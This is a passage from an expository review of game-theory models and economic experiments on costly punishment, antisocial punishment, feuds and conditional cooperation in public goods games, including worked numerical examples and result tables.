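The models above explain how punishers last once there are enough of them. A lone punisher among free riders is much worse off, because she has to punish everyone else. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) proposes that punishers can get started if agents are allowed to decline to take part.

One study simulated a population of 100 agents. Five agents at a time, picked at random, could each join a public goods game or keep a safe income of 1. Those who joined could contribute 1 each, and the game tripled the total and split it equally among them. Punishers contributed and then paid 0.3 to fine each free rider 1. Agents tended to copy others who were doing well and occasionally switched strategy at random.

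When everyone who joins free rides, they get nothing, so agents who stay out do better and become more common. Once most agents stay out, the groups are very small. In a group of two, each contributed unit returns 1.5 to its contributor, so even a selfish agent does better by contributing. Contributors then spread and the groups get larger. In a group of five, each contributed unit returns only 0.6 to its contributor, so free riders spread and the cycle starts again.

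Punishers can enter this cycle while free riders are scarce, because they have almost nobody to punish, so they earn as much as other contributors. Once punishers are common, free riders struggle to return. A free rider who meets four punishers receives 2.4 from the pot and pays 4 in fines, losing 1.6 overall, whereas he would have gained 2 by contributing.

The table shows how much of the time the population was in or near each state, in the limit where random switches are very rare.

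| Version of the game | Punishers | Other contributors | Free riders | Agents who stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining is optional | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Joining is compulsory | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Joining is optional, no punishers | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Joining is optional, punishers also fine those who stay out | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

These figures are shares of time. When random switches are rare, a new type either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so nearly all agents have the same strategy at any given moment. The population therefore consisted almost entirely of punishers for 72% of the time, rather than being a lasting mixture with a punishing majority. Variety matters in this model because it lets the population escape from universal free riding.

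The last row shows that more punishment isn't always better. Fining agents who stay out protects punishers once they are established, but makes it harder for them to get established. Hauert and colleagues also let punishers fine second-order free riders, meaning contributors who failed to punish. This made very little difference, because punishers, free riders and non-punishing contributors were rarely present together, and without free riders nobody can see who is unwilling to punish.

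Letting agents opt out helps only with some kinds of joint effort. Those who stay out must also go without the benefit, which is possible with a hunting party's catch but not with a stable climate, as Hauert and colleagues acknowledge. Staying out must be better than joining a group of free riders. Small groups must also produce as much per member as large ones, which they don't in wars or irrigation works. Even then, optional participation isn't enough without some sanction. *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) reports simulations in which cooperation didn't last when joining a group was optional and open to anyone, but did last when a newcomer needed every member's consent.

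### Free riders who clear the way for punishers

In the game that Hauert and colleagues studied, agents can meet anyone in the population. People mostly deal with their neighbors, and this can change which strategies win. In *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) placed agents on a square grid. Each agent had to play public goods games with its four nearest neighbors, and tended to copy neighbors who did better. An agent could be a free rider, a contributor who didn't punish, a contributor who punished (a "moralist"), or an "immoralist", who free rides but punishes other free riders.

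Free riders win this contest if all agents can meet each other, but moralists often won on the grid. In one simulation, the group received 4.4 times what each contributor put in, and a fine took at least as much from the punisher as from the free rider. Free riders were the most common type after ten rounds, and non-punishing contributors were the most common after a hundred. By round 500, moralists and non-punishing contributors had formed separate clusters with free riders between them. By round 2,000, the non-punishing contributors were gone, leaving a large majority of moralists and a few free riders.

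The separation into clusters explains the reversal. A contributor who doesn't punish does better than a moralist next to the same free riders, because punishing lowers the moralist's own payoff. But once the two types form separate clusters, each cluster has to defend its own border, and moralists do this better because their fines make the free riders at the border less successful. Free riders take territory from the contributors who don't punish, and moralists then take it from the free riders. The free riders therefore remove these non-punishing contributors, known as second-order free riders, which moralists could hardly do by themselves.

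How quickly moralists won depended heavily on when the free riders disappeared. When fines were severe enough to eliminate free riders early, moralists and other contributors earned the same, so their shares changed only by chance. Moralists still won eventually, but some simulations had to run for up to ten million rounds. They won much faster when agents occasionally switched strategies at random, which kept producing a few free riders. In a small range of conditions, where punishing reduced the punisher's payoff very little, moralists needed immoralists' help to hold off ordinary free riders.

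Helbing and colleagues reported which types survive, not how much the agents earn, so their results do not show that a population needs some free riders. A population in which everyone contributes loses nothing when its members are unwilling to punish. Free riders are useful only because they remove contributors who are unwilling to punish, whose unwillingness would matter if more free riders arrived later. In the models of Boyd and of Bowles and their colleagues, by contrast, punishers do best when there is almost nobody to punish. Whether free riders help or hurt punishers depends on whether punishers compete with other contributors inside the same group or at a distance.

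### Deciding who should punish

When fines add up, every additional punisher strengthens the deterrent. But often one punisher is enough, as when a single witness can get a thief arrested, and a second takes on the same burden without adding any benefit. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann calls this situation a volunteer's dilemma. If at least one member of a group acts, everyone gets a benefit U, and each member who acts loses K, which is smaller than U. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing.

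When the members are identical and can't communicate, they have no way to single out one member to act. The only equilibrium in which they all behave alike has each of them acting with some probability. Let q be the probability that a given member does nothing. Acting gives a member U − K for certain. Waiting gives her U unless all N − 1 others also wait, so on average it is worth U × (1 − qᴺ⁻¹). In equilibrium acting and waiting are worth the same, so qᴺ⁻¹ = K/U.

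With four members and a cost half the benefit, q is the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79. Each member acts only 21% of the time, and the probability that nobody acts is 0.79⁴, or about 40%. On average each member gets half of U, so the group gets 2U in total, compared with 3.5U if exactly one member acted. The probability that nobody acts rises with group size, reaching 46% with ten members.

Now suppose everyone knows that one member can act at a lower cost than the rest. She is the obvious person to act, and if the others expect her to, they have no reason to act themselves. This can help the group even if the average cost stays the same. If her cost is 0.35U and each of the others' is 0.55U, the average is still 0.5U, but the group's total payoff when she alone acts is 3.65U, compared with 2U for the identical group. The gain comes mostly from knowing who should act.

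Differences between members make this outcome natural but don't guarantee it. As *Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma* explains, a group of N members has N equilibria in which exactly one member acts, so a group could also settle on a member with higher costs. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which, strangely, the member with the lowest cost acts least often, because each member must fail to act just often enough to keep the others willing to act. If one member's cost is 0.4U and the other three have costs of 0.5U, the first acts only 8% of the time, each of the others acts 26% of the time, and nobody acts 37% of the time.

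In experiments, groups tend to leave punishment to the member who can do it at the lowest cost. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013) set up punishment as a volunteer's dilemma and found that it sustained cooperation while punishers and non-punishers coexisted. When the cost of punishing varied between members, groups tacitly coordinated in this way, which made punishment more effective and less wasteful. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015), one randomly chosen member of each group of four could steal half of what the other three had. Any of the three could pay to restore the original shares, and in the second half of the experiment doing so also penalised the thief. Groups again relied on the member with the lowest cost, even when punishing left that member worse off.

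In 2009, Rick O'Gorman, Joseph Henrich and Mark Van Vugt compared groups in which every member could punish with groups in which only one member could. The single punisher could not rely on anyone else to step in. Contributions were equally high in both kinds of group, but the groups with a single punisher made larger profits.

These experiments varied the cost of punishing, or who could punish, rather than what people valued. Moral dispositions could have the same effect, because someone who is furious at cheats, or would feel guilty for ignoring them, loses less overall by punishing. But the participants knew who was in the stronger position, and it is harder to know in advance who will feel angry or guilty. If a group doesn't know which member is its one committed punisher, cheats may go unpunished or be punished twice. The case for moral diversity here is therefore strongest in groups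 whose members know each other well.

A strong punisher doesn't always help. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired strong players with weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Punishment brought no benefit beyond that of cooperating, and in some circumstances it made the partner more likely to defect and retaliate. The main advantage of differences between players is that they help settle who should punish, a question that doesn't arise with only two players. Larger groups have other risks, including punishment of people who contributed and the feuds that Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012) studied in *I Dare You to Punish Me*.

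### Is costly punishment real outside the laboratory?

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that these experiments show much less about everyday cooperation than many researchers assume. He accepted that people will pay to punish strangers when an experimenter lets them, but he saw no good evidence that such punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. In the small societies that anthropologists describe, people mostly deal with offenders through gossip, ridicule and avoidance, which demand little of the punisher. When they do something harsher, they usually act together, so no individual bears much of the burden or the risk of revenge.

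One reply is that effective punishment should be rare, because punishers have little to do in every model where they deter people. An anthropologist would see no punishment in a population of perfectly deterred free riders. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test, because they would also see none among people who had never needed it. Telling the two populations apart requires cases in which people broke the rules or punishment became impossible.

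Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 on the Turkana, East African herders who raid their neighbors for cattle in parties of several hundred. Many of the raiders are neither relatives nor close acquaintances. Some desert or hang back, and their communities punish them with beatings and fines. This supports the claim that punishment sustains large-scale cooperation. It also supports Guala's observation that people coordinate punishment, since the community decides who deserves it and members of the offender's age group carry it out.

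Cross-cultural experiments show that this behavior is not limited to Western students. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich et al., 2006) reports experiments with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents. People in every population were willing to pay to punish, though to very different degrees, and populations that punished more were also more altruistic. These experiments show how widespread the willingness to punish is, but not how often people act on it in everyday life.

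How much punishers stand to lose matters most to the dispute. If ridicule and avoidance work well and take little effort or risk, even a selfish person has little reason to hold back from them, and a population can do without members who punish even when it leaves them worse off. If these methods fail against someone who is violent or has powerful friends, somebody has to take a real risk, and it matters whether anyone in the group is willing to.

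## What happens when agents disagree about what deserves punishment?

A willing punisher helps a group only if she punishes the right people, and members may not agree on who those are. In most of the models above, the punishers contribute and their targets don't, so it is clear who deserves punishment. Real disputes are often less clear. Two people may both want fair contributions, and both be willing to make sacrifices to enforce them, but disagree about what is fair. Each may then see the other's punishment as an offence that deserves punishment.

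### Equal contributions or equal earnings

In the standard public goods game, everyone gets the same return from the pot, so members who contribute equally also earn equally. When some members get a higher return than others, equal contribution and equal earnings become conflicting ideas of fairness. Suppose that Ann and Ben have 20 units each, and that every unit in their shared pot returns 0.9 to Ann and 0.65 to Ben. This is still a social dilemma, because a contributed unit is worth 1.55 to the pair but less than 1 to whoever contributes it. Ann thinks they should contribute equally, but Ben thinks they should earn equally, which means he should give 12 when Ann gives 20.

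| Ann gives | Ben gives | Ann earns | Ben earns | At fault if contributions should be equal | At fault if earnings should be equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 36 | 26 | Nobody | Ann |
| 20 | 16 | 32.4 | 27.4 | Ben | Ann |
| 20 | 12 | 28.8 | 28.8 | Ben | Nobody |
| 20 | 0 | 18 | 33 | Ben | Ben |

Ann and Ben agree that Ben is at fault if he gives nothing. But if he compromises and gives 16, each has a complaint against the other.

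Now suppose they can punish each other, and each unit spent on punishment takes three from the target. Ben gives 12, and both have 28.8. Ann thinks he has underpaid, so she spends 4 units to take 12 from him, which leaves her with 24.8 and him with 16.8. Ben thinks he paid his fair share and was punished for it, and Ann now has 8 more than he does. He spends 4 units to take 12 from her, and both end with 12.8, less than the 20 each would have had if neither had contributed anything.

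The pair would earn 62 in total if both accepted Ann's norm and 57.6 if both accepted Ben's. After this exchange they have 25.6. Neither is selfish, so the loss comes from the difference between their norms, not from having worse members on average.

### Rival norms in experiments

Reuben and Riedl (2013), in *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations*, surveyed people with no stake in a public good game and found clear but conflicting views about fair contributions. Some views were based on efficiency, some on equality, and some on equity, which takes account of members' different circumstances.

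Reuben and Riedl also ran the game itself, in groups of equals and in groups whose members differed in their endowments or in their returns from the pot. Without punishment, free riding grew in every kind of group. With punishment, contributions rose, and members in different positions settled at different levels. In a 2009 version of the paper, they attributed these differences to punishment and found that the norms people enforced were related to equity. So a group can settle on a norm even when outsiders would disagree about which norm is fair.

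However, punishment can start feuds. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, also gave group members different returns from the public good, so that more than one norm was plausible. They define a feud as a series of punishments in which each side retaliates against the other. Punishment was much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud when norms conflicted. This is compatible with Reuben and Riedl's result, since punishment can push a group toward one norm while angering members who prefer another.

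When returns are unequal, people can have conflicting interests as well as conflicting norms. Ann earns 36 under her own norm and 28.8 under Ben's, while Ben earns 28.8 under his own and 26 under Ann's. People in these experiments may have favored whichever norm earned them more, so the feuds are weaker evidence of what happens when people disagree on principle.

### When the target can hit back

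Even people who agree about fairness may resent punishment. In most early experiments, they could do little about it because punishment ended the round and they didn't know who had punished them. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let participants retaliate. They avenged about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than in a version without punishment.

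An earlier working paper, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), describes the design. Groups of four played for ten periods. After each round of punishment, members could pay to reduce the income of anyone who had just punished them. Identification numbers changed every period, so nobody could single out a past punisher in later periods. When groups were also reshuffled each period, participants retaliated against 25% of 136 punishments. Just over half of these retaliations matched the original punishment, and 13% were harsher.

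In the last period of those sessions, participants contributed an average of 3.1 of their 20 units, compared with 1.8 when there was no punishment. In a single control session where targets couldn't retaliate, they contributed 9.3. Actual revenge explains only part of this gap, because the threat of it also made people reluctant to punish.

### Punishing the generous

Some people punish group members who contributed at least as much as they did. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) call this antisocial punishment, and they found it in all 16 student populations they studied around the world. Their 1,120 participants played the four-player game in fixed groups, for ten periods without punishment and ten with it. Punishment worked as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, and nobody learned who had punished them.

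The populations differed only a little in how harshly they punished free riders, but greatly in antisocial punishment. The table gives average contributions, out of 20, for six of them, from Boston, which had the least antisocial punishment, to Muscat, which had the most.

| Population | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
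| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Populations with more antisocial punishment tended to contribute less in the game with punishment (the correlation across all 16 was −0.90). The option to punish raised contributions in 11 populations, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. One likely reason is that punishment doesn't teach free riders to contribute if contributors are punished too. Where antisocial punishment was common, low contributors raised their contributions much less after being punished.

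Revenge probably explains much of this behavior. Participants who received more punishment in one period dealt out more antisocial punishment in the next, and the effect was clear in seven populations. They couldn't identify their punishers, but they had obvious reason to suspect high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest other motives, including a taste for dominance, resentment of do-gooders and a belief that everyone should behave alike. That last belief is a rival norm, since someone who holds it may regard unusual generosity as an offence.

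Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people more readily excused tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The economist Herbert Gintis linked low levels of antisocial punishment to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China is an exception, because it has relatively little of this punishment despite having little political freedom.

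These comparisons do not show that moral diversity caused the damage, because the experiment did not measure how much the members of each population disagreed. Boston's students may have done well because they shared a norm, or because few of them were hostile to generous people. Groups with more antisocial punishment also contributed less when compared with other groups from the same population, which rules out national differences as the explanation. Each extra unit of antisocial punishment was associated with average contributions about 1.3 units lower. But a group may suffer more antisocial punishment because it has more vindictive members.

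### When every type can punish its rivals

Antisocial punishment also poses a problem for theories of how punishment evolved. In the optional game that Hauert and colleagues studied, only agents who contributed could punish. Rand and Nowak removed this restriction in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games* (2011). Their agents can contribute, free ride or stay out, and separately choose whether to punish each of these three types, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies.

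Suppose that in the earlier model nearly everyone stays out for a safe income of 1, and a group of five includes two contributors. Each contributor earns 2 from the game, so contributors should spread. But if the three agents who stay out each fine both contributors, and each fine costs the punisher 0.3 and the contributor 1, each contributor ends with −1 and each of the others with 0.4. Contributors then can't get established, whether or not they punish free riders.

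Free riders can defend themselves in the same way. Suppose a contributor who punishes free riders meets four free riders who punish contributors. She puts 1 into the pot and gets 0.6 back, then spends 1.2 to fine the free riders and loses 4 to their fines, for a total loss of 5.6. Each free rider loses only 0.7. Punishing contributors reduces a free rider's payoff, but it reduces his competitor's far more.

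Rand and Nowak found that once every type could punish every other, punishment no longer increased cooperation, and selection favored substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions. People's behavior in their experiments was consistent with the model. They concluded that punishment is mostly a self-interested way to protect oneself against competitors, rather than an altruistic way to promote cooperation.

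This conclusion depends on who is able to punish. Julián García and Arne Traulsen reported in 2012 that selection could again favor cooperation if free riders could punish contributors but agents who stayed out could not. Whether this restriction is realistic depends on the setting. For example, people who refuse to join a fishing cooperative may be unable to fine its members but may still be able to cut the members' nets.

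### Does punishment pay in the long run?

Punishment can make a group cooperate more without making it richer. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a third option, paying to impose a loss on the partner. This option made cooperation more frequent but did not raise the average payoff. The highest earners tended not to use it, and the lowest earners used it most. But this doesn't prove that punishing made people poorer, because someone with an uncooperative partner earns less and also has more reason to punish.

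Short experiments may also end before a group has recovered its early losses from punishment. In 2008 Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton published an experiment in which fixed groups played for 50 periods. Groups that could punish contributed more and earned about 3 units more per member per period. Gächter explained to Bryner in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* that free riders learned there were punishers in the group, so the threat was usually enough.

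In that experiment, members could punish only once per period, and anonymously, which made it hard to take revenge. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, tested whether the benefit would last when revenge was possible. They compared three versions of the game over 30 periods, with ten groups of four in each version. The first had no punishment, and the second had a single anonymous round of it per period. In the third, members kept the same identification numbers, saw who had punished whom, and could continue punishing for as long as they wanted and could afford to. The averages per member for the last 15 periods were as follows.

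| | Contribution | Spent on punishment | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.5 | – | 22.7 |
| One anonymous round | 14.8 | 0.29 | 27.7 |
| Open-ended punishment | 12.5 | 0.80 | 24.3 |

With one anonymous round of punishment, members punished less over time and ended up earning much more than members who couldn't punish, as in the longer experiment. With open-ended punishment, they still contributed far more than members who couldn't punish, but they did not earn significantly more. Most of the continued punishment came from long feuds in two of the ten groups. With so few groups, the difference in earnings between the two versions with punishment was not statistically significant either.

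Everyone in these groups had the same endowment and return from the pot, so they had little reason to disagree about fairness. Groups whose members held conflicting norms would probably have feuded more.

### Agreeing on a rule or a punisher

Someone who loses money to an unexplained punishment may take it for spite. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2016) tested whether explanations help. 192 students in Valencia played in fixed groups of four, and in ten of the 30 rounds they could punish each other and then retaliate. In some groups, punishers could send a message about how much people should contribute and why. In others, anyone who retaliated had to write to the target. The remaining groups had both kinds of message or neither.

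Groups with either kind of message contributed and earned more than groups without messages, and groups with both kinds did no better than groups with one. Some evidence suggested that members also retaliated less. But every group could punish, so the experiment doesn't show that punishment was still necessary once people could talk. The groups also faced an easier problem than Ann and Ben's. Their members had identical payoffs, so they had to agree only on how much to contribute, not on whether equal contributions or equal earnings are fairer.

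Groups can also decide in advance whom members may punish. Arhan Ertan, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman had groups vote on this in an experiment published in 2009. No group ever voted to allow punishment of high contributors, and most eventually allowed punishment of low contributors, which led to high contributions and high earnings. A vote can stop a vindictive minority from punishing high contributors, but it doesn't protect them in a group where most members resent generosity.

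Another solution is to give one person or institution the sole right to punish. Engelmann and Nikiforakis suggest that the cost of feuds may explain why groups so often leave punishment to police officers, heads of department or senior partners. Herrmann and colleagues also see antisocial punishment as a reason for modern states to discourage revenge and punish centrally. But they think informal punishment is still useful alongside central punishment, since it seemed to work best in countries with a strong rule of law.

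A central punisher can prevent a feud without settling the moral disagreement behind it. If Ann and Ben let a neighbor enforce one of their rules, Ben earns 26 under Ann's rule and Ann earns 28.8 under Ben's. Each earned 12.8 when they punished each other, so each would rather accept the other's rule than feud.

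## Do human groups with mixed moral types cooperate less?

Punishment matters because some people won't contribute without it. Economists have used the public goods game to estimate how common these people are and how they affect the others in their group. They have also regrouped people by type. This changes who is with whom but not the overall mix of people, so it comes close to isolating the effect of variation within a group.

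### Measuring who cooperates

Someone who contributes nothing may be selfish, or she may expect the others to contribute nothing. To tell these explanations apart, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students in Zurich play the usual four-player game. Each student filled in a table showing how much she would give for every average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. She also made one ordinary contribution without knowing what the others were giving.

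A die roll then picked one member of each group whose table would count. If the other three had given 4, 6 and 8, their average was 6, and the fourth member gave the amount she had entered for 6. Any entry could therefore cost real money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who entered more when others contributed more. Most of them entered slightly less than the others gave. Only four matched the others exactly, and 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than the average they were responding to. Another 30% of the students were free riders, who always entered zero. The remaining pattern, shown by 14%, was to roughly match the others up to about 10 units and then give less and less as the others gave more.

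Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used the same table with 140 students and got similar results. Martin Kocher and colleagues used it in three countries in a 2008 study. Burlando and Guala (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agents in Public Goods Experiments*, combined the table with a repeated game, a series of choices about dividing money, and a questionnaire.

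| Where | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, first study | 44 | 50% | 30% |
| Zurich, second study | 140 | 55% | 23% |
| United States | 36 | 81% | 8% |
| Austria | 36 | 44% | 22% |
| Japan | 36 | 42% | 36% |
| Trento, Italy | 92 | 35% | 32% |

The Trento share of conditional cooperators is lower partly because Burlando and Guala put 18% of their participants in a separate category for people who give a lot whatever others do. With samples this small, the differences between countries are uncertain. But conditional cooperators were the most common type everywhere, and nearly every sample had a substantial minority of free riders. At the two Zurich rates, 65% to 75% of random groups of four would include at least one free rider.

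These types are real, but they only loosely predict how much people give. Fischbacher and Gächter gave the table to some students before ten rounds of the ordinary game and to others afterwards. The results were much the same, so playing the game did not change people's type. But the correlation between a student's average contribution in the table and her contributions in the game was only 0.40. Free riders in the first Zurich study, who entered only zeros in their tables, still made ordinary contributions averaging 2 units.

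### How a mixture unravels

In repeated games without punishment, contributions usually start fairly high and then fall. A mixture of types can produce this pattern even if nobody's disposition changes. Suppose a group has one free rider and three conditional cooperators, and each conditional cooperator gives the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round. The conditional cooperators start by giving 10. Each sees the others give 10, 10 and 0, which average 6.7, and so gives 6.7 in the second round. In the third round, each gives 4.4, the average of 6.7, 6.7 and 0.

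The table compares this group with two uniform ones. All four members of the first give exactly what the others gave, while those of the second give 90% of it.

| Round | Conditional cooperators alongside one free rider | Four exact matchers | Four who give 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 10 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 10 | 6.6 |

A single free rider brings the other three members' contributions close to his own within five rounds. But the last column shows that cooperation can also decay without any free riders if everyone gives slightly less than the others did, which the Zurich tables suggest most people do.

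Fischbacher and Gächter tested which cause matters more. Students played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, and before each round they guessed what the others would give. Contributions fell in all six sessions. The students' guesses fell too, but only because contributions had fallen. The researchers then simulated players who formed guesses as the students did. When these players gave exactly what they guessed others would give, cooperation stayed level. When they followed the students' own tables instead, cooperation declined much as it had in the laboratory.

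They then replaced every student with an identical player who followed the average table, giving about 1 unit plus 0.425 of whatever the others gave. Contributions fell almost as fast as with the real mixture, except that they levelled off in the last rounds while the real ones kept falling. Because the identical players had the same average disposition as the students, this suggests that variation by itself did little harm.

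The average table includes the free riders' zeros, so it doesn't show how much better the group would do without them. As a rough calculation, if 23% of the students always enter zero, the average table for the rest is about 1.2 units plus 0.55 of what the others give. Contributions settle at 1.7 units in a population that follows the full average table, and at 2.8 in one without free riders. Removing the free riders would slow the decline but not prevent it, as Fischbacher and Gächter also concluded.

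Their design may understate the effect of variation because the groups changed every round. In the example above, three exact matchers and a free rider have the same average disposition as four people who each give three quarters of what the others gave. If both groups start with an average contribution of 7.5, by the fifth round the average is 1.5 in the mixed group and 2.4 in the uniform one. The mixed group falls faster because the free rider is a quarter of the group but a third of the people each matcher responds to. If groups are reshuffled every round, matchers meet free riders only in proportion to their number in the population, and this extra loss disappears. Reshuffling also breaks up any group that happens to contain four cooperators.

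### Sorting people by type

A more direct test is to group similar people and keep them together. Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, had students at the University of St. Gallen play a single round in groups of three. Each unit contributed returned 0.6 units to every member. The students did not know that their contributions would affect what came next, so free riders had no reason to pretend to be cooperative. The researchers then ranked everyone in the session by contribution and put the top three in one group, the next three in another, and so on. They told the students how they had formed the groups and what their new partners had contributed, and each group then played ten rounds together.

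Sorted groups gave an average of 13.9 units out of 20, compared with 9.5 in groups formed at random.

| Average contribution | Sorted groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Most cooperative third | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| All groups | 13.9 | 9.5 |

The results for the middle third may be the most informative. These students had given about 10 units in the ranking round and began the main game at the same level as the middle third of the random groups, but then increased their contributions. Gächter and Thöni suggest that many people are willing to cooperate but first want to see whether anyone will exploit them.

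The least cooperative students had given 0.8 units on average in the ranking round. The researchers expected them to give next to nothing when grouped together, but judging by the overall figures, they gave about 8. This is possibly because they knew there was nobody generous to exploit, so they could earn more only by cooperating with each other. Their cooperation collapsed in the last round, when it could no longer influence anyone. They did no worse than the least cooperative third of the random groups, and possibly better, but this comparison is biased in their favour. The researchers chose those random groups afterwards because they had contributed least, so those groups were in the bottom third partly through bad luck.

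Burlando and Guala used their four measures to sort people into types. Their 92 participants first played 20 rounds in random groups of four. A week later, most of them played again in groups of a single type. They knew that their groups had changed but not why.

| Type | Average contribution in random groups | In groups of their own type |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperators | 14.6 | 16.5 |
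| Conditional cooperators | 10.4 | 18.7 |
| Free riders | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Unclassified | 8.7 | 10.1 |

The overall average contribution rose from 9.5 to 12.5, mostly because of the conditional cooperators. When grouped together, they gave nearly everything until the sixteenth round, more than the people who were expected to be generous regardless of what others did. Assuming their dispositions had not changed, this suggests that being in mixed groups had lowered their contributions by about 8 units a round.

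However, everyone was playing for the second time, and there was no control group that played both times in random groups. Burlando and Guala argue that experience usually lowers contributions, which would make the true effect of sorting larger than measured. But contributions also tend to recover when a game restarts, as James Andreoni found in 1988. A restart could explain higher contributions in the early rounds, but it is unlikely to explain 16 rounds of almost full cooperation.

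In St. Gallen, the students knew they were with similar people, which may have helped as much as the sorting itself. In *One bad apple?*, de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) tested the two effects separately. They identified selfish people and conditional cooperators in advance, then assigned them to groups with different numbers of each. Only some groups knew their composition. Groups with more selfish members achieved less, because the selfish members gave less and the conditional cooperators gave less in their presence. The drop in conditional cooperators' giving grew with the number of selfish members. Knowing the composition made no real difference to these results, although an early draft, *One Bad Apple* (de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel, 2009), had reported that it did.

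The draft also reports that contributions declined even in groups made up entirely of conditional cooperators. This fits the Zurich tables but not the near-complete cooperation in St. Gallen and Trento. One explanation is that the top contributors grouped together in St. Gallen were unusually generous, having given 18 of their 20 units in the ranking round. Another is that when groups stay together, everyone has a selfish reason to keep cooperation going. In Trento, contributions among conditional cooperators fell to about 12 in the last few rounds, so some of them had probably been cooperating for strategic reasons.

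Axel Ockenfels and Joachim Weimann reported in 1999 that dividing people into more and less cooperative groups had no effect. Gächter and Thöni think this may be because Ockenfels and Weimann judged people by ten rounds of play in a group. A conditional cooperator may contribute little in such a game if their partners are selfish. A failed attempt to sort people leaves the groups about as mixed as before, so this result is better evidence that types are hard to identify than that mixing has no effect.

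### More cooperation, or the same amount in different places?

Putting cooperators together deprives other groups of them. If free riders gave less as a result, sorting might only move cooperation from some groups to others. Whether sorting raises total cooperation depends on how strongly the types influence each other.

Suppose there are twelve exact matchers and four free riders who never give anything. They could form four mixed groups with one free rider each, or three groups of matchers and one of free riders. With a return of 0.4 per unit and matchers who start by giving 10, the two arrangements compare as follows.

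| | Mixed groups | Sorted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution in round 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average contribution in round 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| A matcher's earnings over five rounds | 105 | 130 |
| A free rider's earnings over five rounds | 131 | 100 |

Sorting raises the total because free riders make matchers cooperate less, while matchers can't get free riders to cooperate more. If free riders responded to generous partners as strongly as those partners responded to them, this advantage would disappear.

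The experiments suggest that low contributors influence others more than high contributors do. In Trento, free riders gave about 2 units less when they were separated from everyone else, while conditional cooperators gave about 8 more. In St. Gallen, the average contribution was 4.4 units higher across all the sorted groups than across the random ones, so the gains from sorting outweighed any losses in the bottom groups. The 2009 draft by de Oliveira and colleagues reports that people reacted more strongly when others gave less than they had expected than when others gave more. In an experiment where participants saw each member's contribution separately, more people followed a low contributor's example than a high contributor's. Those participants also tended to give more when the others' contributions were close together, which is some evidence that variation discourages giving regardless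 of the average.

Sorting doesn't benefit everyone, even when it raises the total. The free riders in the example lose 31 units by being separated from the matchers, so they would object to sorting and have good reason to cheat in any test that decided their group. Sorting worked in St. Gallen and Trento partly because participants didn't know that the first round would count toward the grouping, and no employer or school can rely on that for long. Burlando and Guala add that groups must be able to keep newcomers out, since free riders gain by joining cooperators.

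Sorting can also be worse than other remedies. When Gächter and Thöni gave some groups the option to punish, the random ones averaged 16.4 units, more than sorted groups without punishment, although punishing used up part of the benefit. The least cooperative third of those random groups gave 14.1, while sorted groups of low contributors gave only 8.8 even though they punished each other about as much. With punishment available, the least cooperative people seem to do better in mixed groups. The most cooperative people don't need punishment, since they gave as much when grouped together without it as the best random groups gave with it.

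### Different values in working teams

Players in these games can't talk and share no task beyond giving money, whereas colleagues in a firm can explain themselves, divide the work and leave. Some employers nevertheless think shared values prevent shirking. Gächter and Thöni mention a large American steel producer, described by the economist Pankaj Ghemawat, whose managers preferred to recruit "farm boys" because they expected them to have similar values.

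The best-known study of this question is a 1999 field study by Jehn, Northcraft and Neale of work groups at a household moving company. Groups whose members differed more in their values had worse results and lower morale, and their members were less inclined to stay. Informational diversity, meaning differences in education and experience, helped performance more when members agreed on their goals. So a group that wants the benefits of varied knowledge may first need some agreement on values, at least those that concern the work.

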